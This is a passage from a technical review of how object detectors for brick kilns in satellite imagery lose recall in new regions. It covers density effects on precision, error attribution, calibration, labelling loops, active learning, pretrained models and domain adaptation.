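A detector can miss many more objects in a new region without losing precision. Suppose a region has 0.1 kilns per km², and a detector has a recall of 0.8 and raises 0.02 false alarms per km². In 1,000 km² it finds 80 of the 100 kilns and raises 20 false alarms, so its precision is 0.8. In a new region with the same density, the detector's scores fall, recall drops to 0.4 and false alarms drop to 0.01 per km². It now finds 40 kilns and raises 10 false alarms, so its precision is still 0.8. People who check only the boxes on the map would not notice that the number of missed kilns has risen from 20 to 60. If false alarms had stayed at 0.02 per km², precision would have fallen to 0.67, still a much smaller drop than the one in recall.

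Precision can also fall when recall and the false alarm rate stay the same. If recall stays at 0.8 and the false alarm rate at 0.02 per km², but the new region has only 0.04 kilns per km², precision falls from 0.8 to 0.62.

This effect matters for the four-region kiln test because kiln density varies widely between the regions. The densities are reliable because Patel and colleagues searched each entire area by hand. However, they drew the West Bengal area around kilns they had already identified, so its density is probably much higher than in the surrounding countryside. The false alarm rates in the table come from their exact counts of 421, 206, 83 and 47.

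| Left-out region | Kilns per 1,000 km² | False alarms per 1,000 km² | Recall | Precision | Precision at 100 kilns per 1,000 km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 113 | 61 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Lucknow | 124 | 52 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| West Bengal | 311 | 130 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Ahmedabad | 42 | 14 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

The last column uses a correction that Hoiem and colleagues call normalised precision. It keeps each region's recall and false alarm rate but uses the same n in the formula for every region. Ahmedabad had the lowest precision in the test but also the fewest false alarms per km², and its corrected precision is the highest of the four. Its uncorrected precision was low because kilns are rare there and the detector found few of them. West Bengal's false alarm rate is more than twice as high as anywhere else, but its many kilns had raised its uncorrected precision.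 The correction lowers it from 0.44 to 0.19.

The detector drew only 19 boxes per 1,000 km² in Ahmedabad, compared with 106 in Delhi. This is consistent with both kilns and background scoring lower in Ahmedabad, but the land around the city may also contain fewer things that look like kilns.

The corrected figures assume that false alarms don't depend on the number of kilns. But some false alarms are badly fitting or wrongly typed boxes on real kilns, and these may explain part of West Bengal's high rate. Patel and colleagues also don't say whether the test included tiles without kilns. If it left them out, the false alarm rates are too low, especially where kilns are sparse.

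Average precision (AP) also depends on how common the objects are. Hoiem and colleagues tested a detector on photographs containing 4,528 people and 244 cows. Its AP was 0.410 for people and 0.214 for cows, which suggests that people were easier to find. When precision was calculated as if both classes had the same number of objects, n, AP was 0.214 for people and 0.311 for cows. Comparisons of precision inside and outside the training region should therefore also report false alarms per km², or use the same n for both.

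### Where a detector can lose an object

Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced misses to particular parts of two detectors, the two-stage Faster R-CNN and the one-stage RetinaNet. Both start with rough boxes, called proposals, and then score them and adjust their positions. The method counts a box as covering an object if its IoU is at least 0.5, and a score as high enough if it is at least 0.3. For each missed object, it works through these questions:

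1. Does any adjusted box cover the object? If not, look at the proposals. If one of them covered the object, the detector moved the box off it during the adjustment. If none did, the detector never proposed the object.
2. If an adjusted box covers the object, does it have a high enough score for the right class? If so, non-maximum suppression removed it in favour of a higher-scoring box that fits worse.
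3. If not, does it have a high enough score for a wrong class? If so, the detector confused the object with another class.
4. If no class scored high enough, the detector treated the object as background.

The table shows the percentage of misses from each cause on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and on ExDark, a collection of photographs taken in poor light. Both detectors were trained on COCO.

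| Where the detector lost the object | Faster R-CNN, COCO | RetinaNet, COCO | Faster R-CNN, ExDark | RetinaNet, ExDark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never proposed | 20.0 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Box moved off the object | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Scored as background | 58.2 | 77.9 | 54.0 | 66.9 |
| Wrong class | 12.2 | 9.5 | 23.0 | 20.4 |
| Good box removed as a duplicate | 7.1 | 6.6 | 13.6 | 12.7 |

For most of the missed objects, the detector placed a box well but scored it as background. Miller and colleagues link this to the imbalance in training, where almost all candidate boxes contain background. RetinaNet loses few objects at the proposal stage because it scores every box in a dense grid (163,206 boxes for a 640 × 480 image), while Faster R-CNN passes only about 1,000 to its next stage.

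The causes of misses vary with the conditions. On images of household objects that a person turned in front of a robot, wrong-class misses rose to about 56% of all misses for Faster R-CNN and 64% for RetinaNet, probably because the training photographs rarely showed the objects from such angles. In images from robots exploring underground, 83% to 95% of the misses were objects scored as background. None of these tests moved a detector to a new geographic region, so their percentages are a poor guide to the misses in a kiln map. The method would still work for a kiln map, although Miller and colleagues designed it for detectors that start from a fixed set of anchor boxes. The YOLO11 model in the kiln test has no anchor boxes, so a tester would have to treat every raw box it produces as a proposal.

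The "scored as background" group includes both an object whose box scored 0.29 and one whose box scored 0.001. A lower threshold would recover the object at 0.29, but one low enough to recover the object at 0.001 would probably also produce false detections on thousands of fields and rooftops.

Objects lost at the proposal stage limit what any later fix can achieve. Deshmukh and colleagues express this as a formula for the detector's output y in a target region, given an image x and possible proposals b:

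P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | b, x) P(b | x) db

The first factor is what the detector does with box b once it has proposed it, and the second is the chance that it proposes b at all. If almost no proposals land on real objects, improving the first factor helps little. A two-stage detector that proposes boxes on only 70% of the kilns in a new region can't exceed a recall of 0.70, however well it classifies them. Deshmukh and colleagues recommend measuring each stage separately in the new region. The measures are the share of objects with a good proposal, the classification accuracy when the detector is given the true boxes, the average position error of correct detections, and the gap between scores and actual precision.

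### Telling the causes apart

Researchers can learn a lot about a detector from its saved boxes, even without access to its internals. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) describes the program used for the error analysis of the climate-zone detectors in the previous section. The program needs only the boxes and the reference labels. It corrects each of six error types separately and measures how much AP rises.

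| Error type | Definition | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | Change the class |
| Localisation | Right class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Move the box onto the object |
| Both | Wrong class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Delete the box |
| Duplicate | Right class and position, but a higher-scoring box already matches the object | Delete the box |
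| Background | IoU of less than 0.1 with every object | Delete the box |
| Missed | An unmatched object that no classification or localisation error explains | Remove the object from the total |

The invented test region from the first section has five kilns, six predicted boxes and an AP of 0.68. If both false alarms lie on background, deleting them raises AP to 0.80, a gain of 0.12. Removing the fifth kiln, which has no box, from the total number of kilns instead raises AP to 0.85, a gain of 0.17. If the false alarm with a score of 0.71 overlaps the fifth kiln with an IoU of 0.3, the program records one localisation error in place of a background error and a miss. Correcting that error raises AP to 0.97, a gain of 0.28.

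The program corrects each error type separately and measures the gain against the original results. Some other tools correct the types one after another, which makes the last type seem more important than it is, because deleting a false alarm raises precision more when few others remain.

It helps to run TIDE twice, once on the boxes above the threshold used for the map and once on all boxes down to a score of almost zero. If an object is missing from the first set but has a well-placed box of the right class in the second, the threshold removed it. The name "localisation error" can mislead. When Miller and colleagues compared TIDE's error types with what had happened inside the detectors, they traced most localisation errors to the classifier. Often a well-placed box existed, but a badly placed box with a higher score had replaced it.

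A threshold sweep shows how many of the missed objects a lower threshold would recover. It uses the whole precision-recall curves of the out-of-region detector and the matched in-region model, as described in the section on designing a test. Recording false alarms per km² at each threshold also shows how many false alarms the lower threshold adds. Taylor and colleagues' results show how much this number can vary. They kept a YOLOv8 detector unchanged and looked for thresholds that would keep the average share of missed objects per image below 20%.

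A single threshold for all kinds of bad weather left 25% of objects undetected in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand reduced misses to about 19% in each condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On another set of street images, a threshold chosen on clear days left 28% to 36% of objects undetected at night. Lower thresholds reduced misses to below 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Many of the objects missed at night evidently scored no higher than the background, so lowering the threshold was not a practical remedy.

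The tester can also recompute recall while ignoring the class, and again with the IoU threshold lowered from 0.5 to 0.1. Together, these checks help the tester choose from the remedies in the table.

| Result in the new region | Where the detector lost the objects | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A lower threshold recovers most misses with few extra false alarms | At the threshold | A lower threshold for that region |
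| A lower threshold recovers them only with a flood of false alarms | Scored as background | Training on images from the region |
| Recall rises sharply when any class counts | Wrong class | More examples of the confused classes, or a map without types |
| Recall rises sharply when a looser box counts | Badly fitting box | Corrected box sizes, or no change if the map needs only locations |
| No box covers the object at any score | Never proposed | More proposals per image, or sharper or enlarged images |

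*Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery with Noisy and Sparse Geo-Annotations* (2022) shows that different remedies can reduce different kinds of error when training labels are incomplete and badly placed. Finding unlabelled objects in the training images greatly reduced missed objects, and correcting the boxes greatly reduced localisation errors. The detector reached an AP50 of 72.1 with box correction alone and 73.3 with both steps.

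### Cars that detectors found but boxed badly

A detector can appear to miss most objects in a new country even though it has found them. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes around cars from laser scanner measurements. They used five driving datasets, one from Germany, three from the United States and one from Boston and Singapore, and tested a detector trained on each dataset on all five. A box counted as correct only if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.7. When tested on cars up to 70 metres away in the American Waymo dataset, a detector trained on Waymo had an AP of 67.9, and one trained on the German KITTI dataset had an AP of 12.3.

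To find out why detectors trained elsewhere missed cars in KITTI, Wang and colleagues lowered the IoU required for a detection to count. Below 0.4, these detectors did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. They had found the German cars, but their boxes were too inaccurate to meet the original requirement.

The main problem was the size of the boxes. The best-selling car in Germany was a compact about 4 metres long, while the best-selling one in the United States was a pickup truck about 5 metres long. The detectors tended to draw boxes of the sizes they had learned, and small errors in length, width and height multiply. A box that lies entirely inside the true one but is 20% too short, 10% too narrow and 10% too low has an IoU of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.65, so the car counts as missed.

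Wang and colleagues tried several corrections. The table gives the AP for cars up to 70 metres away when the detector is trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo, and vice versa.

| Method | Trained in Germany, tested in the US | Trained in the US, tested in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| Add the average size difference to each predicted box | 13.1 | 3.7 |
| Resize the cars in the training data, then train further | 49.4 | 47.1 |
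| Train further on 10 labelled local scenes | 55.3 | 51.8 |
| Give each detected car its true size | 63.0 | 60.6 |
| Detector trained in the test country | 67.9 | 68.9 |

Giving each detected car its true size closed most of the gap, which confirms that size was the main cause. That correction uses the test labels, so a practical method resizes the training cars instead. It needs only the average length, width and height of local cars, which vehicle offices or sales websites can supply. The method changes each labelled box by the difference between the two countries' averages, stretches or shrinks the laser points inside it to match, and then continues training the detector on the altered scenes.

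Adding the full size difference to the predicted boxes worked badly because it overcorrected them. The laser points carry some information about a car's real size, so the boxes were already partway to the local sizes.

Box size should matter less in satellite images than in laser scans, because a satellite image shows the whole outline of a kiln. A laser scanner records only one side of a car, so the detector has to estimate the rest from its training data. The usual IoU requirement for satellite images is also looser, at 0.5 instead of 0.7. Lowering the requirement is still an easy test for any detector, because it needs no new training.

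### Detector scores under domain shift

Whether a threshold keeps its meaning in a new region depends on calibration. A detector is well calibrated if its scores match its precision, so that about 70% of the boxes with a score of 0.7 are real objects. Researchers usually measure the mismatch by sorting the boxes into groups with similar scores:

calibration error = Σ (share of all boxes in the group) × |precision in the group − average score in the group|

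The sum covers only boxes that the detector drew, so a detector can be perfectly calibrated and still miss most of the kilns.

The density formula shows that calibration can fail even if every kiln and every field scores the same as before. Among boxes with a given score, the odds that a box is a real object are proportional to the object density n. If a region has 0.1 kilns per km² and half of its boxes scoring 0.5 are kilns, the odds are 1 to 1. In a region with 0.04 kilns per km², the odds are 0.4 to 1, so only 29% of the boxes scoring 0.5 are kilns. Someone with a rough estimate of the local density can correct for this by multiplying the odds by the ratio of the local density to the original one, here 0.4. The correction doesn't work if the kilns or the background also look different.

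Calibrated scores make it possible to set a threshold from the cost of each kind of error. Taylor and colleagues let λ stand for the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss. If a box has a probability p of being a real object, keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp. Keeping it is therefore the better choice when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

An agency willing to check nine wrong boxes to find one more kiln should keep every box with at least a 0.1 probability of containing a kiln. Taylor and colleagues estimate this probability from the detector's outputs for each box, such as its size, position and scores for other classes, using a model fitted to 21,831 labelled street images. The rule depends on accurate probabilities, and a model fitted in one region may give inaccurate ones in another.

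*Localization Recall Precision* (Oksuz, 2018) combines box fit, precision and recall into one error measure, then picks the threshold with the lowest error for each class. The 2023 driving experiment used thresholds of this kind, and its miss rate of 58.1% shows that thresholds tuned on familiar images can work badly elsewhere.

Recent work has tried to improve confidence scores under domain shift. *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) builds a detector on an image-generation model. Its calibration error on three unfamiliar collections was 8.5%, 8.7% and 5.5%, lower than that of a Faster R-CNN baseline. The thesis *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) fits a correction to unlabelled images from the new domain, using an estimate of the model's accuracy there, whereas the usual methods need labelled validation images.

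Detectors that find objects from a written description can also miss an object because of how the description is worded. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) reports that, in tests on plant images, the same object could score 0.78 with one description and 0.15 with another. A threshold of 0.25 would keep the object with the first description and drop it with the second. The paper's thresholds come from labelled synthetic images because the real images had no labels, and it warns that scores may differ between the two kinds of image.

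The common recalibration methods change the scores of a class's boxes but not their order, so they can't rank a kiln above a field that was mistaken for a kiln with a higher score. Taylor and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kuzucu and colleagues in which such a correction cut the calibration error on artificially foggy street images from 18.5 to 10.0, but the fog still made the detector less accurate. Recalibration helps when missed objects score just below the threshold and still rank above most of the background, but if they rank among the background, the detector itself has to change.

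## Adding labelled images from more regions

The most direct way to reduce misses in a new region is to label images from it, or from regions like it, and retrain the detector. The main difficulty is the time this takes, because kilns are sparse and people have to search a lot of empty land to find a few. Patel and colleagues covered about 120 km² an hour when they labelled their first four regions by hand. At that pace, Uttar Pradesh, the largest of the five states they wanted to map at about 241,000 km², would have taken about 2,000 hours. They had people check a detector's output instead.

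### The kiln project's labelling loop

1. The group trained a detector on the 1,621 hand-labelled kilns from the four regions.
2. They ran it over the whole of Uttar Pradesh with a score threshold of 0.25, which gave 26,978 detections.
3. People looked at every detection and deleted the wrong ones. They confirmed 15,627, or 58%, in about 112 hours, which is 15 seconds per detection.
4. The group added the confirmed kilns to the training set, trained the detector again and ran it over all five states.
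5. People checked the new detections in the same way.

After the retraining, 82% of the detections in Uttar Pradesh were correct, compared with 66% to 76% in the other four states. The detector had by then trained on kilns from Uttar Pradesh, so the lower range is a better guide to its precision in a state without labels.

The time saved may be smaller than the comparison of 112 hours with 2,000 suggests. *Scalable Methods for Brick Kiln Detection and Compliance Monitoring from Satellite Imagery* (Mondal, Patel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, cites air quality experts who need six to eight hours to scan 3,600 km². At that speed, scanning Uttar Pradesh would take 400 to 540 hours. The experts may only note where each kiln is, though, while the group's hand-labelling also recorded a rotated box and a kiln type.

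Sustainability Lab later went through the cycle four times to build *SentinelKilnDB*, which covers 2.8 million km². Checking took 208 hours, while searching all that land at 120 km² an hour would have taken about 23,000 hours.

### What hand-validation leaves out

Hand-validation removes false alarms, but it can't add a kiln that the detector missed. Every new training set therefore contains only kilns that an earlier detector found.

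Suppose a state has 1,000 kilns, of which 700 look like the ones in the training images and 300 don't. The detector finds 630 (90%) of the familiar kilns and 30 (10%) of the unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar kilns are 30% of the state's kilns but less than 5% of the new labels. Every label is correct after checking, so the training set looks clean despite this imbalance.

The missed kilns can also do harm. If one lies in a training tile, it has no label, so training treats it as background and lowers the score of anything that looks like it. In the example, up to 270 unfamiliar kilns could push the detector's scores down while only 30 push them up. Missed kilns will probably often share a tile with kilns the detector found, because kilns cluster. Mondal and colleagues found that 684 of 762 kilns around Delhi had another kiln within 1 km, and the tiles that Patel and colleagues used are about 3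 km wide.

The loop can still raise recall, because the confirmed kilns give the detector examples of local soil, fields and building styles. In Uttar Pradesh, the count rose from 15,627 after the first round to 17,335 after the second, so the first round missed at least 1,700 kilns. But the rise doesn't show how many are left. Even if the count stopped rising after a few rounds, the detector might still be missing kilns that it can't learn to find from its own detections. Sustainability Lab describes its final dataset as having "near-zero false positives" but doesn't report its recall.

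Training on a model's own predictions, without anyone checking them, leaves the same gaps and adds the false alarms.

### Finding the missed kilns while labelling

The most reliable fix is to draw some tiles at random and have people label everything in them without seeing the detector's boxes. One percent of Uttar Pradesh is about 2,400 km², which would contain about 170 kilns at the density found so far. Searching that area at the group's own pace would take 20 hours, adding less than a fifth to the 112 hours of checking. The labels would include kilns that the detector had not boxed at any score, and no kiln in those tiles would be left unlabelled and treated as background. Some of the tiles should be kept out of training so that the group can measure recall on them.

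Where kilns are rare, most random tiles will be empty. People can sample more heavily in districts known for brickmaking, as long as every other district still has some chance of being selected. A sample drawn only from known kiln districts would again leave the detector without training images from the other districts.

Lowering the score threshold during labelling also finds more kilns. Checking 10,000 extra boxes at 15 seconds each takes about 42 hours, and the finished map can still use the higher threshold. Testing several thresholds on the fully labelled tiles first can show whether enough of the extra boxes would be kilns to justify that time.

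Active learning uses the model's own uncertainty to choose which images people label next. Agarwal, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Scalable Identification of Brick Kilns from Satellite Imagery with Active Learning*, tried it with a classifier that decides whether an image from the Delhi area contains a kiln. They began with 22 labelled images, added one image at a time and trained a little further after each. One of their rules picks the image with the highest entropy:

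H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability the model gives each of the two answers. Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the model gives a kiln a probability of 0.5. It is 0.20 at a probability of 0.05 and 0.01 at a probability of 0.001. Another rule, which the paper calls subset entropy, picks the least certain image from those the model already classifies as kilns.

The table gives the number of images people had to label before the F1 score came within a given distance of the score from training on all 2,209 images.

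| Distance from the full-label F1 | Entropy | Subset entropy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| 10% | 17 | 13 | 78 |
| 5% | 33 | 33 | 200 |

Choosing images by entropy does reduce labelling, but it may not find the kilns that matter most here. If the model gives a kiln a probability of 0.001, the image has almost no entropy and is ranked among the last to be labelled, along with the empty fields. Subset entropy skips every image that the model classifies as "no kiln", so it misses the same kilns as hand-validation. The experiment could hardly reveal this problem because 28% of the images it chose from contained kilns, whereas in a real state almost none do.

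Choosing images by the model's uncertainty also works poorly when the model has learned very little. *Foundation-Assisted Active Learning for Object Detection Annotation* (2026) compares selection rules for detectors on satellite and aerial images. In one comparison, a detector trained on 300 images chosen by entropy had an mAP of 1.3, against 4.0 for 300 random images. The paper's method, which uses a large pretrained model to rely less on the detector's noisy early boxes, reached 6.0. These scores are all very low, but the method's advantage on two well-known datasets was also largest at 10, 20 and 50 labelled images. *Active-SAOOD* (2026) selects individual objects for labelling, and its advantage over random annotation was greatest when people labelled only 1% of the objects.

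For a kiln map, it makes sense to split the labelling time between random tiles and tiles chosen by active learning. Random tiles can turn up kinds of kiln missing from the training data, and active learning can then find more examples of kinds the detector detects with low confidence.

The detections that people reject are also useful as training images labelled "no kiln". Mondal and colleagues noticed that their classifier sometimes mistook power plants for kilns, probably because both have chimneys. It made this mistake on 33 of 4,738 power plant images, and on 1 after further training that included other power plant images labelled "no kiln". Such training mainly improves precision.

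### More regions or more images

Adding labelled images from more regions usually also makes the training set larger, so a better score may come from the variety of regions or from the number of labels. In the RWDS benchmark, for example, detectors trained on several hurricanes beat the average single-hurricane detector but often not the best one, and the training sets differed in size.

In *GridTracer* (2021), a system that maps power grids from aerial images, a tower detector trained on images from all its regions did better than detectors trained only on the region where they were tested. The pooled training set was more varied but also contained more towers, so the comparison doesn't show how much the variety helped. The system still generalised badly when trained on two regions and tested on a third. *FOTBCD* (2026), a dataset for detecting changes in buildings, draws its training images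 from 25 French departments with different climates, terrain and architecture. Models trained on it transferred in a more balanced way than models trained on less geographically diverse datasets. The paper attributes this to geographic diversity, but the comparison doesn't hold the number of images fixed.

*GeoDE* (2023), a collection of photographs of everyday objects from six world regions, includes a fairer test. It compares a model trained on 38,353 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with one trained on the same number of images but with 29,820 of them replaced by GeoDE photographs. The second model did better on most types of object in a third collection. This supports training on images from more regions, but the models had to name objects, not find them, and GeoDE and ImageNet may differ in how people took the pictures as well as where.

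Keeping the number of training scenes equal doesn't isolate the effect of variety if the more varied set includes scenes from the place where the model is tested. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) compares models that predict how traffic scenes develop. One trained on 63,000 scenes from nuPlan, a driving collection, and another on 63,000 scenes from nuPlan and a second collection, Argoverse 2. The test scenes came from Argoverse 2. None of them was in the training data, but the mixed model had trained on other scenes from the same source, so its advantage may come from those local scenes rather than from variety.

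Beery and colleagues' wildlife-camera results are mixed on whether images from more places help. When they trained on a quarter, half or all of the images from the same ten cameras, accuracy at new cameras was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. Going from half to all of the images added only 0.4 points, so more images from the same places soon helped little. But when they trained on one, two, three, five and ten cameras, the error at new cameras for a given number of training examples seems to have depended little on how many cameras the examples came from. All the cameras were in one part of the American Southwest, so going from one to ten added much less variety than going from one Indian state to ten would.

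A fair comparison of training sets for a detector holds the number of labelled objects fixed. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), a collection of street images from European cities, tests for regional bias with 15,000 pedestrians in every regional training set. The dataset has only a fifth as many night images as day images, so the paper also cuts the day set down to match the night set before comparing them. A detector trained on the reduced day set still did significantly worse at night than one trained on night images.

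The four kiln regions would allow a small version of this experiment. One detector could train on 441 kilns from Delhi and another on 147 kilns from each of Delhi, West Bengal and Ahmedabad, with Lucknow held out for testing. If the second detector found more of Lucknow's kilns, extra images could not be the reason. But Delhi's kilns are 95% Zigzag, so the mixed set would also contain many more fixed-chimney kilns. Separating the effect of place from the effect of kiln type would require both training sets to have the same mix of types, which is impossible with these data because Ahmedabad has only one Zigzag kiln.

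The evidence for spreading labels over many regions will remain indirect until someone runs such a test at a larger scale. Spreading them is still probably the better choice when nobody knows what the next region looks like, because each added region raises the chance that some of the training images resemble it. When the next region is known, it is better to label images from that region.

### How many local labels a detector needs

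Mondal and colleagues measured how recall recovers as local labels are added. They trained a classifier on 26,000 images from Bangladesh, 1,700 of which showed kilns, and tested it on half of 10,025 images from the Delhi area. In four-fold cross-validation in Bangladesh, precision was 0.94 and recall was 0.93. In Delhi, precision fell only to 0.87, but recall fell to 0.66, so the classifier missed 34% of the kiln images.

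They then added images from the other half of the Delhi set to the training data. The number of kiln images in each row is an estimate based on the share of kilns in the whole Delhi set.

| Share of the Delhi images used in training | Kiln images among them | Recall, Delhi images only | Precision, Delhi images only | Recall, with Bangladesh | Precision, with Bangladesh | F1, with Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
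| None | 0 | | | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 1% | ~10 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 5% | ~50 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 10% | ~100 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 25% | ~260 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 50% | ~520 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Adding ten local kiln images made no difference. Adding about 50 raised recall from 0.66 to 0.81 and closed roughly 70% of the F1 gap between training on no Delhi images and training on half of them. Adding about 100 closed more than 90% of that gap. With 50 local kiln images, also training on images from Bangladesh raised the classifier's precision from 0.77 to 0.90 and left its recall nearly the same. Recall sometimes falls as the training set grows, so differences of a few hundredths are probably noise.

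The curve may overstate how much local labels help, because the classifier may have been trained on images of the same kilns it was tested on. Each image is about 224 metres across, a kiln is about 150 metres long, and annotators labelled an image as a kiln if it showed at least a fifth to a quarter of one. The 762 Delhi kilns produced 1,042 kiln images, so many kilns appear in more than one image. The paper describes the test set only as half of the Delhi images. If the split was random, some kilns were in both halves.

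Local labels also help mainly near where they come from. Mondal and colleagues ran the classifier trained on Bangladesh and half of Delhi on 28 other districts and checked its detections by hand. Precision was 82% overall, compared with 94% in the Delhi test, and ranged from 55% to 95% when calculated from the counts for each district. They could not measure recall in these districts.

Agarwal and colleagues found a similar loss with four other combinations of network and data. Trained on Bangladesh alone, the four networks had a precision of 0.92 to 1.00 around Delhi and a recall of 0.45 to 0.71. Trained on 2,209 local images, they had a recall of 0.94 to 0.96. Recall therefore differed between networks by up to 0.26 before local training and by up to 0.02 after it. Testing them only in the region they were trained on would have given almost no indication of which network would miss the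 most kilns elsewhere.

These are classifiers, which don't have to place a box, so a detector will probably need more local labels. It may not need very many, since ten labelled American scenes recovered about 77% of the AP that the car detectors trained in Germany had lost, though much of that loss came from the size of the boxes.

The detector's design also matters. *A Data-Driven RetinaNet Model for Small Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2025) compares a new bird detector with an older one. Both were trained first on images from the Everglades in Florida, then on nine other datasets, with at most 1,000 labelled birds from each. On one of the nine, the new detector scored 63.7 and the older one 45.2 with identical training data. On a dataset of penguins, the older detector failed to train.

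AI agents can now build models that score well with very few labels. In *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026), agents design, train and select models for satellite and aerial images with little human input. On OpenEarthMap, a land-cover collection, ten labelled tiles raised the score from 19.0 to 58.9, higher than a standard network trained on all the labels. The score is the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over land-cover types. Across six tasks, the agents used 0.2% to 4.3% of the training labels to reach 69% to 100% of the score they got with every label.

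Kilns are harder to label with this little effort. Every pixel of a land-cover tile has a label, but ten tiles of the size Patel and colleagues used would contain about seven kilns at Uttar Pradesh's density. The agents also need labels to choose between candidate models. If they set aside one tile for that, as on OpenEarthMap, they would often have to choose between kiln detectors using one kiln or none.

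### Large pretrained models

Pretraining on a large general image collection makes a detector less dependent on its own training regions. Mondal and colleagues trained the same classifier with and without pretraining on ImageNet. Without it, recall fell from 0.72 in Bangladesh to 0.35 in Delhi, a loss of 51%. With it, recall fell from 0.93 to 0.66, a loss of 29%. Most detectors have been pretrained this way for years, so the losses in the earlier studies already reflect its benefit.

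Newer models train on far more images, often paired with text, and some can look for an object from a written description without any labelled examples. This has worked badly on kilns so far. Batra (2026), in *Brick Kilns from Above*, tested Falcon Perception, a model that outlines whatever a phrase describes, on 12 sharp satellite tiles from the kiln dataset. The phrase "brick kiln" produced no outlines on any tile, "oval brick kiln" produced outlines on six, and "rectangular brick kiln" on four. Gemma 4, a general model that takes images and text, named the right kiln type on 8 of the 12. Batra, one of the researchers behind the kiln datasets, concluded that better wording could not fix the remaining errors and suggested training a detector on the labelled kilns. The test was small, and its tiles came from places with kilns, so it gives little idea of how many false alarms these models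 would raise.

In *Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale*, Nazir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two pretrained models in five cities, from Kabul to Kathmandu, but their scores don't show how many kilns the models missed. They report F1 scores of 0.45 to 0.53 for RemoteCLIP, which matches satellite images to text. These scores depended on local labels, because a small classifier on top of the model was trained on 350 labelled tiles from each city. The scores are also averages over the two classes, so if one tile in twenty has a kiln, a model that always answers "no kiln" gets 0.49. For the other model, Rex-Omni, the paper's table lists scores of 0.15 to 0.25 as F1, but the text defines them as the share of images in which the model produced a valid box.

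Training on labelled kilns makes pretrained models much better, but not better than detectors such as YOLOv11L. In the in-region results from Sustainability Lab, the satellite foundation models CopernicusFM and SatMAE scored 62.5 and 58.8 when kiln type was ignored, while YOLOv11L scored 84.9. The lab's table of results in other regions includes neither foundation model, so it's unclear whether their scores drop less in a new region. For YOLOv8L-Worldv2, a detector pretrained with both images and text, the table shows about the same drop between Uttar Pradesh and Dhaka as for RT-DETR.

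RWDS reports a more favourable result. Grounding DINO, also pretrained with images and text, lost a smaller share of its score between Indian and American floods than the older Faster R-CNN did, but the remaining gap was still too wide for a usable map.

Training on local labelled images can bring detectors that search from a text description level with conventional ones. *Towards benchmarking Western Bluebird detection in the wild* (2026) uses more than 6,000 labelled images from 41 recording sessions, in which the birds fill only a small part of the picture. These detectors did poorly without further training. After training on the bluebird images, one of them, YOLO-World, had the highest precision, F1 and mAP50 of all the detectors tested, but Faster R-CNN had the highest mAP when the score also rewarded tighter boxes.

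A large pretrained model can be the wrong choice when there are very few local labels. *Label-Efficient School Detection from Aerial Imagery via Weakly Supervised Pretraining and Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares training sets of 50, 100, 300 and 443 images. SatlasNet, a detector pretrained on satellite images, underperformed with few labels, although such models can do well with more. The paper's own method first trains an ordinary detector on a large set of rough, automatically made labels for schools, then fine-tunes it on 50 to 100 careful ones. Pretraining on rough labels for schools worked better than pretraining on clean labels for many other objects. A kiln project could pretrain on the unchecked detections it already has, but these would leave out the kilns its detector missed, so the careful labels would have to come from fully searched tiles.

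## Adapting a detector without labels from the new region

Unsupervised domain adaptation uses unlabelled images from the new region, which a mapping project already has. Some methods make the two regions' images look alike to the detector, and others train the detector on its own predictions. Results on real changes of region are mixed, and an adapted detector often does worse than the original.

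### Making the two regions look alike

A detector turns an image into features, lists of numbers that describe each part of the image, and then uses them to find objects. Adversarial alignment trains the detector to produce features that don't reveal which region an image came from. The part that finds objects, which learned from the old region's labels, should then also work in the new region.

The method adds a small network, the discriminator D, which estimates from the features the probability that an image comes from the new region. Kay, Haucke and colleagues (2024), in *Align and Distill*, who rebuilt five adaptation methods in a common framework to compare them fairly, give the loss for a batch of B images as

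L = −(1/B) Σ [d log D(θ(x)) + (1 − d) log(1 − D(θ(x)))]

θ(x) stands for the features of image x, and d is 1 for an image from the new region and 0 for one from the old. The loss is 0.11 if D gives the correct region a probability of 0.9 for every image, and 0.69 if it always gives each region a probability of 0.5. Training adjusts D to lower the loss and the detector's features to raise it. At the same time, the usual training on the old region's labelled images keeps the features useful for finding objects.

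The alignment loss doesn't distinguish kilns from fields. Suppose 20% of the image patches from the old region show kilns, but only 2% of those from the new region do. The two sets of features can match only if some of the old region's kilns get the same features as the new region's background, which makes kilns harder to tell from fields. Deshmukh and colleagues describe a similar effect, in which background dominates the alignment because it fills most of each image, and this can pull the features of objects towards those of the background. They also think strong alignment often makes boxes less accurate, which a study reporting only mAP would not reveal.

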